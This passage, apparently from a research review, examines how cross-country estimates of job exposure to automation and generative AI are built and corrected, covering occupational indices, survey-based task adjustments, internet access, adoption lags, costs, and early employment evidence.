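Richmond tested this assumption with detailed Finnish data. Replacing the modelled mix of four-digit occupations with the real one changed each of the four shares by at most 0.85 percentage points. This is good evidence that two-digit data can give reasonable national totals, even though they combine very different jobs. But Finland is only one country, and a rich one, so the result may not hold where the jobs within a group differ more from the American mix.

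These six countries show the range of results:

| Country | Higher automation potential | Likely to reorganise | May grow | Less immediate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 17% | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Greece | 17% | 23% | 13% | 47% |
| Luxembourg | 13% | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% | 16% | 41% |
| Romania | 10% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| Latvia | 9% | 30% | 13% | 48% |

Sweden and Romania have the same share of jobs with higher automation potential. However, more Swedes work in exposed jobs that Richmond expects to be reorganised or to grow, while most Romanians work in jobs that AI is not expected to change much soon. A single figure for automation would not show this difference.

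Differences between member states reflect only their mix of occupations, because each occupation has the same classification throughout the EU. The comparison with the United States is harder to interpret. Richmond attributes Europe's smaller automation share to its occupational mix, but also re-estimated for Europe how necessary people are in each job and how much demand would grow if prices fell, and changed the cut-off for exposure. The published figures do not show how much each of these changes contributes to the gap of four percentage points.

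### Why the ranking of rich and poor countries reversed

Bowles found the largest shares of jobs at risk in some of the EU's poorer members, and the World Bank's 2016 World Development Report estimated that machines could technically do more of the jobs in developing countries than in rich ones. Estimates for generative AI rank rich countries higher. Both kinds of estimate use the same arithmetic, so the rankings differ because of the occupation scores.

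Clerks have high scores in both the older and the newer measures, but the newer ones raise the scores of many professionals and lower those of people who work mainly with their hands. Consider two invented countries:

| | 2013 score | Newer score | Share in richer country | Share in poorer country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 0.10 | 0.40 | 50% | 10% |
| Clerks | 0.98 | 0.70 | 30% | 10% |
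| Farm labourers | 0.87 | 0.10 | 20% | 80% |

With the 2013 scores, the average is 0.52 in the richer country and 0.80 in the poorer one. With the newer scores, applied to the same employment data, the averages are 0.43 and 0.19.

The older ranking also depends heavily on how researchers classify farmers. Frey and Osborne gave crop labourers a probability of 0.87, but farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers only 0.05. If a researcher matched the farm workers in the example to the second category, the averages would fall to 0.35 in the richer country and 0.15 in the poorer one, and the poorer country would no longer look more susceptible. Where most people farm their own land, this one matching decision can affect the result more than all the other scores together.

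The two rankings do not necessarily contradict each other. Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while the newer indices mostly measure exposure to generative AI. A farm labourer can have little exposure to a language model and still lose work to a mechanical harvester. The newer results show that poor countries are less exposed to generative AI, but not that their jobs are safer from machines in general. If robots became much better at physical work, the ranking could reverse again.

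### How much the white-collar share explains

Murugan and colleagues found that the white-collar share of a country's workforce (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) explains 91% of the variation in average exposure between countries. National income per person explains 77%. Adding income to the white-collar share raises the variation explained only from 91% to 93%.

The formula for average exposure shows why. Let s be the white-collar share, W the average score of white-collar workers, and B the average score of everyone else:

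n = sW + (1 − s)B = B + (W − B)s

If W and B, the average exposure of white-collar and other workers, were the same in every country, exposure would rise in a straight line with the white-collar share. With fixed scores, the data come close to this, because W and B can differ between countries only through the mix of jobs within each category. Murugan and colleagues report a slope of 0.242. Together with their figures for Burundi, this implies a line of about 0.18 + 0.24s, where s is the white-collar share, so white-collar workers average about 0.43 and other workers about 0.18.

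| Country | White-collar share | Exposure implied by the line | Published exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 74% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| United States | 61% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| India | 14% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Mozambique | 5% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The line is too high for Mozambique because 73% of its workers are in agriculture, which has lower scores than most other work outside offices. Sales workers cause errors in the other direction, since they count as blue-collar in this division but have higher scores than farmers. Counting them as white-collar raises the R² to 0.96.

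Murugan and colleagues also built a simple measure from ten O\*NET ratings. They averaged five that go with high exposure, such as reading comprehension and working with computers, and subtracted the average of five that go with low exposure, such as stamina and static strength. This measure explains 97% of the variation between countries, so it is nearly as good for ranking them as an index that required scores for almost 30,000 tasks.

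The choice of AI index hardly affects the country ranking either. The World Bank reports correlations across occupations of 0.55 to 0.91 for six versions of the Felten, Eloundou and ILO measures. Murugan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.954 between the Eloundou and ILO–NASK scores for two-digit groups, and of 0.993 between the resulting country rankings. A more recent index by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger gives almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.990.

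This agreement makes it very likely that countries with more office work are more exposed to current AI, but it is weak evidence that the scores for particular occupations are right. Two indices could disagree about accountants, lawyers and software developers and still rank countries almost identically, as long as both scored office workers higher than farmers. The detailed scores matter more within a country, because the white-collar share counts payroll clerks and nurses the same way.

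## Allowing the same occupation to differ between countries

An accountant in Accra may keep paper ledgers while one in Chicago uses accounting software, but fixed scores treat the two jobs as equally exposed. The OECD estimates of 2016 and 2018 scored workers from their own survey answers, but they covered mostly rich countries and an older generation of machines. Since then, researchers have used similar surveys to compare tasks in rich and poor countries and to adjust the scores for AI.

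### Routine work under the same job title

Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*, measured how routine people's work is in 47 countries, from Kenya to Norway. They counted work as more routine if people could not change the order of their tasks, filled in forms and never gave presentations. Solving long problems, reading professional journals, writing code and supervising others counted as non-routine. They combined each worker's answers into one index:

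RTI = ln(R) − ln((A + P) / 2)

R is the worker's score for routine tasks, A the score for analytical tasks such as solving problems, and P the score for non-routine tasks that involve other people. A manager who follows fixed procedures gets a higher index than one who spends the day on new problems.

Managers, professionals and technicians do more routine work in poorer countries. Among clerks, the amount of routine work has no clear relation to national income. Craft workers and machine operators do the most routine work in middle-income countries.

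American job descriptions therefore fit some countries much better than others. The correlation between how O\*NET and the survey answers rank occupations is 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries, but only 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest. One reason is that poorer countries such as Bolivia and Ghana have many street sellers, and O\*NET describes selling as work that involves a lot of dealing with people, which makes it look non-routine. In these countries, O\*NET data imply that sales and clerical jobs are less routine than managerial and professional ones, while the workers' own answers suggest that they are fairly routine.

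The gap could have come from using a survey instead of O\*NET. The 2019 study tested this by giving each occupation in every country the average PIAAC answers of American workers in that occupation. The results looked much like those from O\*NET, so most of the gap must come from what people in each country reported.

Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, compared 42 countries and also found more routine work within the same occupation in developing countries, again especially among managers, professionals and technicians. Differences in tasks between countries came more from what people do within occupations than from how many people work in each occupation.

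The two studies disagree about middle-income countries. Caunedo and colleagues found that routine work falls steadily as national income rises, while the 2019 study found the most routine work with information in the middle of the range. They also made STEP comparable with PIAAC in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 2019 study turned PIAAC's five answers into yes or no at chosen cut-offs, to match STEP. Caunedo and colleagues consider any such cut-off arbitrary, and they distrust some of STEP's answers, because 63% of respondents in Ghana and 56% in Sri Lanka skipped the reading questions. They used computer use to fill the gap. For reading, they fitted this equation to the PIAAC countries:

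READ = α + β × COMP

COMP is average computer use in an occupation and country, READ is how much people in that occupation and country read at work, and α and β are the fitted numbers. They then put computer use from STEP into the equation to predict reading in the STEP countries, and did the same for six other kinds of task.

This assumes that a given amount of computer use goes with the same amount of reading in Ghana as in Norway. When Caunedo and colleagues let the link vary by national income and occupation, their predictions hardly changed. The predictions also correlated strongly with the actual STEP answers for most tasks. However, the poorest PIAAC country they used was Ecuador, where income per person is a fifth of the US level, while Ghana's is less than a tenth. The PIAAC data therefore cannot show whether the link changes at Ghana's level of income.

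### Splitting a gap into structure and task content

If scores can differ between countries, the gap in average exposure has two parts. Occupational structure is the part that comes from different numbers of people in each occupation, and task content is the part that comes from different work within each occupation. For countries A and B:

n_A − n_B = Σ (s_jA − s_jB) × (e_jA + e_jB)/2 + Σ (e_jA − e_jB) × (s_jA + s_jB)/2

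As before, s_j is occupation j's share of workers and e_j is its score, but the score now also depends on the country. The first sum is the structure term, which multiplies the difference in shares by the average score. The second is the task content term, which multiplies the difference in scores by the average share.

In the example with fixed scores, the two countries averaged 0.52 and 0.25. If surveys showed that clerks, shop assistants and farm workers in the poorer country should score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, its average would fall to 0.165, and the gap between the countries would grow from 0.27 to 0.355.

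| | Richer country | Poorer country | Structure | Task content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks | 50% at 0.70 | 10% at 0.45 | 0.40 × 0.575 = 0.2300 | 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.0750 |
| Shop assistants | 40% at 0.40 | 30% at 0.30 | 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.0350 | 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.0350 |
| Farm workers | 10% at 0.10 | 60% at 0.05 | −0.50 × 0.075 = −0.0375 | 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.165 | 0.2275 | 0.1275 |

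Structure accounts for 64% of the gap and task content for 36%.

Some researchers weight both parts by one country's figures instead of by averages. Structure comes to 0.27 with the richer country's scores, and task content comes to 0.17 with its employment shares. These add up to 0.44, which is 0.085 more than the actual gap, mainly because clerks' scores differ most between the two countries and the poorer country has few clerks. This kind of decomposition therefore needs a third term, here −0.085, and the result depends on where the researcher puts it.

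### A score for AI from 18 survey questions

In 2025 Lewandowski and colleagues rebuilt the Felten index, which scores occupations by how closely AI applications relate to the abilities each occupation requires. O\*NET rates those abilities only for American jobs, so the researchers estimated them from workers' answers to a survey.

1. They chose 18 PIAAC questions, on subjects such as supervising others, reading manuals, calculating prices, physical work and using email.
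2. For each O\*NET ability, they fitted a regression to about 4,700 American workers. It predicts how relevant the ability is to the worker's occupation from the worker's answers to between three and eight of the questions.
3. They kept 35 of the 52 abilities, dropping those with both a weak link to AI and a poor fit with the survey answers. In the United States, an index built from these 35 has a correlation of 0.98 with the full one.
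4. They applied the American equations to workers' answers in 53 countries, and weighted each estimated ability by its exposure in the Felten index.

In slightly simplified notation, the score for worker i is:

E_i = (1/K) Σ_j A_j R_ij

R_ij is the estimated relevance of ability j to the worker's job, A_j is the ability's exposure to AI, and K is the number of relevant abilities in the occupation.

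Written comprehension, for example, has an exposure of 0.64. Its equation uses three questions about how often people use email, give presentations and plan their own activities. Someone who does all three every day gets 0.192 + 0.107 + 0.206, or 0.505. Multiplied by 0.64, that adds 0.32 to the sum. Someone who never uses email but gives the same answers to the other two questions gets 0.313, which adds 0.20. Two people with the same job title can therefore have different scores, whether or not they work in the same country.

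When the researchers averaged the new scores for each two-digit occupation in the United States, the averages had a correlation of 0.91 with the original Felten index and 0.92 with the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. This shows that 18 general questions are enough to rank broad American occupations. The researchers had fitted the equations to the same American workers and occupations, so these correlations don't test how well the method works abroad.

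For another 55 countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan, the researchers had no survey answers, so they predicted each occupation's exposure from national statistics such as income per person, internet use and university enrolment. This extended a method that *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022) applied to routine work. They fitted a separate model for each broad occupational group and tested candidate models by leaving out one country at a time. The final models explain 84% of the variation for managers but only 25% for elementary occupations such as cleaners and labourers.

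That brings the total to 108 countries. The researchers made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest one with a survey, so the study has no estimates for countries such as Burundi. Scores for the countries without surveys are predicted partly from national income, so they are not independent evidence that exposure rises with income.

### How much the adjustment changes

Average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American average with the original Felten scores, and about 0.8 below with scores that reflect each country's own tasks. According to the study, earlier comparisons such as the IMF's therefore overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

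Scores change most for managers, professionals and technicians, whose exposure rises clearly with national income. These are the occupations in which the 2019 study found more routine work in poor countries. Clerks are the most exposed group at every income level, and their scores vary less, except for a sharp rise in the richest countries. The average score of white-collar workers (W in the earlier formula for the white-collar share) is therefore lower in poor countries than fixed scores assume.

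Across the 53 countries with surveys, task content explains 78% of the variation in average exposure. The study's figure of 22% for occupational structure combines 31% for structure itself with −9% for the overlap between the two, measured relative to the United States. If the overlap were split equally, task content would account for about three-quarters of the variation and structure for about a quarter.

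The 78% is hard to reconcile with the gaps of 0.5 and 0.8, which suggest that structure accounts for more than half of the difference for the poorest countries. The unit may explain part of the discrepancy. Because scores for individual workers also vary within occupations, one US standard deviation may represent more exposure in the new measure than in the old one. The variation also covers all 53 countries, 34 of which are high-income countries with fairly similar mixes of occupations.

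Leaving out skilled farm workers also reduces the role of occupational structure, because the share of farmers is one of the largest differences between rich and poor workforces. In the invented countries, clerks make up 56% of the remaining workforce in the richer country and 25% in the poorer one once farm workers are removed. The gap shrinks from 0.355 to 0.229, and task content accounts for 70% of it instead of 36%, though nobody's work or score has changed. The 78% therefore applies to work outside farming, and occupational structure would probably matter more for whole workforces.

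The researchers also combined their scores with employment data for 94 countries, and compared where the most and least exposed quarters of workers live.

| Country group | Share of all workers covered | Share of the most exposed quarter | Share of the least exposed quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-income | 25.9% | 59.1% | 11.9% |
| Upper-middle-income | 34.0% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Low- and lower-middle-income | 40.2% | 16.7% | 61.8% |

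In regressions on about 200,000 workers, the share of people in a country's industry who use computers had the strongest link with exposure, accounting for 24% to 45% of the variation between countries. Workers' education, literacy and other personal characteristics accounted for about 17%, including about 10 percentage points from literacy alone.

The link between computer use and exposure is strongest where more than 60% of workers use computers. Computer use is 75% in the United States and 58% in China, and a difference of that size is associated with 0.10 more exposure, or 15% of the exposure gap between the two countries. Among people in the same broad occupation with the same level of education, those with the highest literacy test scores are about 0.13 US standard deviations more exposed than those at the second of four levels.

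These regressions compare different places and people at one time, so they do not show that buying computers or teaching people to read better would raise exposure by these amounts. The share of the variation attributed to each factor also depends on which measure of development the model includes. Computer use accounts for 41% of the variation when the model includes national income, but only 24% when it includes the World Bank's Human Capital Index, which is less than education and skills combined.

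Among 13 high-income countries that took part in both PIAAC cycles, average exposure rose in all but Hungary between the 2010s and 2022–23, and tended to rise more where it had started lower. Changes in the mix of occupations played only a small part, so an estimate with fixed occupation scores would have missed most of the increase.

### Adjusting the ILO–NASK scores

In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues tested whether the same problem affects the ILO–NASK index. They used surveys from 46 countries, 31 in PIAAC and 15 in STEP, and measured four features of each two-digit occupation in each country: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work, and non-routine work with other people. They then fitted this model:

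e = f₁(computer use) + f₂(manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal) + error

Here e is the occupation's original exposure score, which is the same in every country. Each f is a curve, not a straight line, so the effect of a little more computer use can depend on the current level of use. The adjusted score is the exposure the model predicts from the four features, and it can differ between countries.

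If business professionals in one country use computers and analyse problems about as much as sales workers typically do elsewhere, and resemble them on the other two measures, the model gives them a score close to that of sales workers. It therefore treats a difference between countries within one occupation the same way as a difference between two occupations.

After the adjustment, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall considerably in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. Countries' scores also spread further apart and follow national income more closely. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that fixed scores probably overstate exposure in poorer countries, which agrees with the 2025 study.

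Their comparison of tasks by income group supports this. In high-income countries, analytical work increases from Gradient 1 to Gradient 3 of the index. In middle-income countries, analytical work starts lower and increases much less, so highly exposed occupations there involve less of the analytical work that language models are good at.

The model also loses useful information because it uses only the four features of each occupation. Gradient 4, which consists mostly of clerical jobs, has the highest exposure but less computer use and more manual work than Gradient 3. Because the model relies on these features, it will probably score some clerks too low, even in rich countries.

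The adjustment applies only to average scores. The gradients also depend on the spread of task scores, and the surveys give no new spread, so Gmyrek and colleagues did not reclassify occupations. Their estimate that about 15% of jobs in low-income countries are exposed therefore uses fixed scores. If the adjustment is right, that figure is too high, but they do not estimate by how much.

### Problems with the surveys and the American equations

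The 2025 study assumes that survey answers reveal the same abilities everywhere as they do in the United States. American office workers who read and write a lot generally use email, so using email is a good sign of written comprehension in the United States. But a court clerk in Ghana might read documents all day without using email. Temizel's models of automation risk had already given some reason to doubt the assumption, because they became less accurate when they used one set of coefficients for several countries.

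Some of the American coefficients are also odd. In the equation for written comprehension, planning one's own activities less than once a month adds 0.202 compared with never planning them, while planning them every day adds 0.206. How often people plan hardly matters among those who plan at all, but answering "never" lowers the estimate slightly more than never using email does. The published equations have no constant term (a starting value that every worker gets), and the planning question may partly serve as one. If people in Mexico or Turkey answer "never" more often than Americans because their supervisors plan the work, the method will underestimate how much they need to read.

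STEP has no questions about planning one's own activities or time, so the researchers fitted separate equations for its answers. These equations give the same habits different weights. In the STEP version, not using email lowers the estimate for written comprehension by 0.054, while in the PIAAC version the difference between daily use and none is 0.192. To test how much the questionnaire matters, the researchers recalculated exposure in the PIAAC countries using only the questions and answer options that STEP offers. The rank correlation with their full measure was 0.69 across countries and 0.72 across occupations within countries. Correlations of this size are high enough to separate very different countries, but not to rank similar ones with much confidence.

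STEP's urban samples probably make poor countries look more exposed than they are. For example, if village schools have fewer computers and less paperwork than city schools, the true gap with rich countries is larger than estimated.

The age of the STEP interviews may have the opposite effect. The increase in exposure among the 13 high-income countries shows that tasks can change noticeably within a decade, but no repeat survey shows whether Ghana or Kenya has caught up. Most of the surveys also predate language models, so neither study can measure how AI has changed tasks.

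### Exposure as a stand-in for computer use

In the STEP countries, the adjustment by Gmyrek and colleagues depends on a single survey measure, computer use. Like Caunedo and colleagues, they predicted the model's other three inputs from it. If nurses and shop assistants in Accra used computers equally often, they would get the same adjusted score, whatever else they did at work. The lower positions of Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka thus reflect how little people there used computers at the time of the survey.

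The 2025 study uses a wider range of answers, but email appears in 31 of its 35 equations. Daily email use raises the estimate for written comprehension and lowers the one for static strength, the ability to lift and push. The equation for written comprehension includes none of the survey's questions about reading. Exposure partly measures whether people use email, spreadsheets and programming languages, so it is bound to be higher where more people use computers. This weakens the finding that computer use is the main reason for differences between countries.

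The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems. They start from different AI indices but draw on the same two families of surveys, and both lower a country's score if its workers seldom use computers.

The 2019 study offers better evidence that the work itself differs. Its index of routine work includes only one question about computers, on programming, which few people do in any country. The index is based mainly on whether people solve problems, read, supervise, give presentations and control the order of their tasks. The study still found that managers, professionals and technicians do more routine work in poorer countries. So the direction of the adjustment for these occupations is probably right, though its size is much less certain.

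The purpose of the estimate determines whether low computer use should lower exposure. Software could largely take over the work of a clerk who copies paper forms by hand. The clerk's score should therefore stay high in a study of what machines could do if employers equipped their offices, but a lower score makes sense in a study of what AI could change in the office as it is now.

The choice also affects any later correction for internet access. A researcher who lowers clerks' scores because few of them use email, and then excludes clerks without an internet connection, counts part of the same disadvantage twice. Gmyrek and colleagues avoid this by applying their internet correction to the original scores and keeping the task adjustment separate.

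## Allowing for access, cost and delay

Even an accurate score for what AI could do in a Ghanaian office does not measure whether the office can get online, whether the software would cost less than employing the clerk, or how many years will pass before anyone installs it. These conditions vary more across countries than the technology does, and researchers have tried to correct for each of them.

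### Internet access

Gmyrek and colleagues used answers from 32 surveys to divide exposed jobs by whether the worker has internet access. The Latin American and West African surveys ask whether the household has a connection, while PIAAC asks how people use computers, phones and tablets. The researchers used the PIAAC answers to build several possible measures of everyday use outside work, and chose the one that best matched the Latin American data for Chile, which is in both collections (97.2% compared with 97.4%).

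For another 18 countries, they predicted access with a logistic regression. It uses each person's sex, age, education, occupation and industry, along with national figures such as income per person and access to electricity. If p is the probability that a worker has internet access, each job splits into two parts:

exposed and connected = e × p

exposed and unconnected = e × (1 − p)

Here e is 1 if the job is exposed and 0 if it is not, and p is the worker's chance of having access. Where a survey asked about access, p is 1 or 0. A driver in an exposed job with a predicted 30% chance of access counts as 0.3 of a connected job and 0.7 of an unconnected one.

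The model's predictions were right for 83% of the people whose answers the researchers could check. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of them had access. If 80% did, predicting access for everyone would have been right 80% of the time. However, errors about individuals partly cancel out in a national total, and the surveys behind the model include several very poor countries.

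Adjusting for internet access makes no difference in Switzerland or Singapore, where about a third of workers have exposed jobs and all of them have access. In Mali, 12% of workers have exposed jobs, but only a tenth of them have internet access, which leaves 1.2%. The adjustment therefore raises the ratio of Switzerland's share to Mali's from about three to one to nearly thirty to one.

Two common occupations show where the difference comes from:

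| | Poland | Guinea-Bissau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop assistants, share of employment | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Shop assistants with internet access | Nearly all | 4.3% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers, share of employment | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Drivers with internet access | All | 7.8% |

Before the correction, these occupations add 8.3 percentage points to exposure in Poland and 6.5 in Guinea-Bissau. After it, they still add about 8 points in Poland but only 0.3 in Guinea-Bissau.

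The results cover 49 countries with 43% of the world's employment. In these countries, 441.8 million jobs are in Gradients 1 and 2 of the ILO–NASK index, where AI is more likely to help workers than to replace them. In 66.9 million of those jobs, or 15%, the worker has no internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues think the real gap in access is larger, because many of the poorest countries lack good data.

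Most people whose jobs AI might automate have internet access, even in poor countries, because they tend to be clerks and professionals. In low-income countries, 13.2% of college graduates have such jobs, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may experience the disruption from AI sooner than the gains in productivity.

Few jobs in low-income countries are at risk at first, but those few are among the better ones available. Clerical work also helped many women into employment in today's rich countries, and Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could prevent this from happening in poorer ones.

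### A connection at home and a connection at work

These figures are meant to show whether people could use AI in their jobs, but they measure internet access at home or internet use in free time. A shop assistant with a smartphone may work at a stall that keeps its accounts in a notebook. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, only about a third of urban workers in 11 developing countries with STEP surveys used a computer at work.

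An earlier ILO and World Bank study of Latin America and the Caribbean suggests that digital access matters a good deal. The World Bank reports that 30% to 40% of jobs in the region were exposed in some way, 2% to 5% were at risk of automation, and 8% to 12% could become more productive. But poor digital infrastructure would prevent up to half of the jobs that could become more productive, about 17 million, from doing so.

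Gmyrek and colleagues describe the obstacle in the Latin American study as a lack of basic digital technology at work. By their newer measure, which leaves out access at work, 15% of augmentable jobs are held back, compared with nearly half in the Latin American study. The two studies also cover different countries and use different versions of the ILO's index, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap.

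A worker's own internet connection may not matter for automation. An employer can replace a clerk who has no internet at home, and a call-centre worker can lose a job because a client abroad starts using AI. Home access therefore probably overstates how many people can benefit from AI and may understate how many it could displace. Correcting both errors would sharpen the contrast that Gmyrek and colleagues found. The exception is an office that still runs on paper, which is hard to automate even if its clerks have internet at home.

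### Adoption lags

For its 2016 report, the World Bank applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to employment in developing countries. It estimated that machines could technically do about two-thirds of jobs in those countries, compared with 50% to 60% in the United States and Europe. Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, gave figures of 85% for Ethiopia, 77% for China and 69% for India in a speech covered in Devex's *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift?* *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018), a Center for Global Development paper, put the two-thirds at 1.8 billion jobs.

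None of these figures allows for delay. The World Bank also published a second set, in which it lowered the probabilities for countries that had been slow to adopt earlier technologies. It took the lags from research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. A chart shows the corrected shares for each country. Brookings (2017) later redrew it and concluded that slower adoption makes jobs safer in the short term in most of the developing countries shown. The World Bank's discussion of the chart gives no corrected average to compare with the two-thirds, which may be one reason the larger figures became better known.

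Frey and Osborne's probabilities are difficult to correct for delay because they have no date, while a lag is a number of years. Researchers therefore have to assume how quickly machines spread once they arrive. Suppose machines could do 60 of every 100 jobs in a rich country and 80 of every 100 in a poor one. Also suppose that employers in both countries automate those jobs at a steady pace over 20 years, but the poor country starts 10 years later.

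| Years since the rich country started | Jobs automated in the rich country | Jobs automated in the poor country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 80 |

The poor country looks safer after 20 years but worse off after 30, so a share corrected for access, cost and delay means little without a date.

Firms can also take years to reorganise after they buy new technology. The World Bank describes a rise in British investment in information technology between 2000 and 2004. The investment increased demand for non-routine skills, but firms replaced few routine workers during those years, partly because firms tend to reorganise their staff in recessions rather than booms.

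Past lags may overstate the delay for AI, because people can use a chatbot on a device they already own. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that ChatGPT is reaching users much faster than the internet did. But it also shows that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. Past lags are probably a better guide to robots, which firms have to buy, install and maintain.

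### Wages and the break-even point

In the overview of its 2016 report, the World Bank gave low wages as a reason why firms in poorer countries would profit less from investing in technology. A simple version of the condition for automating a task is:

F/T + m < N × s × w

F is the cost of building and installing the system, T is the number of years it lasts, and m is its yearly running cost. N is the number of workers who do the task, s is the share of their time it takes, and w is the yearly cost of employing one of them. The left side is the system's yearly cost, and the right side is the value of the labour it saves each year. The formula ignores interest and any difference in quality.

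Suppose ten clerks spend 30% of their time on data entry. A system that could do this work costs $60,000 to install, lasts five years and costs $8,000 a year to run, for a total of $20,000 a year. If each clerk costs $40,000 a year, the system saves $120,000 of labour a year and is worth buying. If each clerk costs $4,000 a year, it saves only $12,000, which is less than it costs. At that wage, a firm would need at least 17 clerks for the system to save money.

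A large employer can find automation worthwhile even where wages are low. According to the World Bank, new systems at Pakistan's central bank made 3,000 of its 12,000 employees redundant, and the savings went towards higher pay for those who stayed.

Low wages also offer less protection to firms that compete with foreign ones. In a January 2016 blog post, the World Bank noted that robots in German car factories cost half as much as human workers in Chinese ones. A Chinese factory could lose business to German factories that use robots even if it never bought any itself. By then, Chinese firms had become the largest buyers of robots.

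In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated the break-even point for computer vision in the United States. In their example, a small bakery has five bakers who each spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. At $48,000 per baker, a camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost. Across the economy, they found automation would have been worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do. Even if costs fell by 20% a year, they expected it to take decades before automating these tasks became worthwhile for firms.

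Cost estimates require much more detail than exposure scores. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which covers more than 420 O\*NET tasks that involve vision, measures how many judgements each task needs and how many possible answers each judgement has. Identifying an animal's species may take one judgement with 500 possible answers. Another task may take 20 judgements with two possible answers each, such as whether a part is working. The researchers had ChatGPT produce the first estimates of these numbers, so their cost estimates depend partly on a language model, as many exposure scores do.

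### Falling prices

The 23% estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It was based on a firm paying to develop a vision system for a particular task, but general-purpose models can now interpret many kinds of images without special training. Prices have also fallen much faster than 20% a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

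If running the model were the only cost, even a large difference in wages would not delay automation for long. A price that falls 13-fold a year drops tenfold in about 11 months, so a firm that pays a tenth of American wages would reach the break-even point about 11 months after an American firm. If the price fell only 5-fold a year, the delay would be about 17 months.

But firms also have to pay to connect the software to their records, train staff and check the results. In the example of the ten clerks, even if the system cost nothing to run, installation would cost $12,000 a year, which is exactly what the low-wage firm would save. Some of this work is done at local wages, so it may cost less in a poor country, and AI can increasingly write the software. Still, firms surveyed for the World Bank's 2026 report gave lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI.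 Cheaper language models also do little to lower the price of robot motors or mechanical harvesters.

### Local conditions in a single score

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) includes local conditions in the scores themselves. A language model judged 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed if current technology could feasibly take over a meaningful share of the labour under that country's conditions, such as its infrastructure and how firms organise production. This technology includes machines that use no AI.

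When conditions were changed from American to local ones, 43.2% of the judgements for low-income countries changed from exposed to not exposed, compared with 6.7% for high-income countries. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These are shares of a list of tasks, not of jobs, so they are not comparable with the ILO's figures.

Software that follows fixed rules accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. The share for machines that do physical work rises from roughly 5% in low-income countries to 25% in high-income ones. This pattern is expected under the break-even condition, because simple software usually needs less investment than a robot.

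The method removes the need to choose separate corrections, but it is harder to inspect. A reader can more easily check how many Malians have internet access than why a language model rated a task uneconomic in Mali. National income and internet use are the best predictors of a country's exposure in the atlas. This pattern is plausible, but it would also appear if the model based its ratings mostly on each country's general level of development.

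### The gap between rich and poor countries

The corrections for access, delay and cost overlap. Poor countries were slow to adopt earlier technologies partly because their wages were low and their electricity and telephone networks were limited. A researcher who makes all three corrections in full will therefore lower the estimates too far.

Each correction generally lowers estimates more for poor countries than for rich ones. Poor countries already have lower exposure on generative AI scores, so the corrections widen the gap. But they start with higher shares of automatable jobs under Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so allowing for delay and cost narrows that gap and could reverse it.

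The correction for low wages is likely to shrink soonest for office work that people already do on computers, because the price of AI is falling quickly. It should last longer for physical work, where machines remain expensive. Any correction for delay shrinks as poorer countries catch up. Lack of access may last longest for people such as drivers and shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau, who need devices, electricity and affordable connections before a cheaper model can help them.

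## How the estimates compare with adoption and employment

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that machines could take over high-risk jobs in "perhaps a decade or two". Two decades would end in 2033, so no employment figure published before then can disprove their 47% estimate. Even in 2033, a defender could say that the technology existed but employers chose not to buy it. Researchers have therefore tested the narrower claim that jobs and countries with higher scores later differ from the rest in employment, unemployment or the use of AI.

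### Jobs once said to be at risk

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) is the main international test. Georgieff and Milanez took Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates, which put 14% of jobs at high risk, and followed employment in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and 18% in the safer half. Every occupation has equal weight in these averages, however many people work in it.

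The estimates identified slower-growing jobs, but with some large errors. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, with half of their jobs above the threshold, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals.

Less educated workers are also more likely to be in occupations with high risk scores. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Over the next seven years, the low-educated share of the working-age population fell by an average of 4 percentage points. Some of the slow growth in risky jobs may therefore be due to a shrinking supply of the workers who usually do them, and the comparison does not separate this from the effect of automation.

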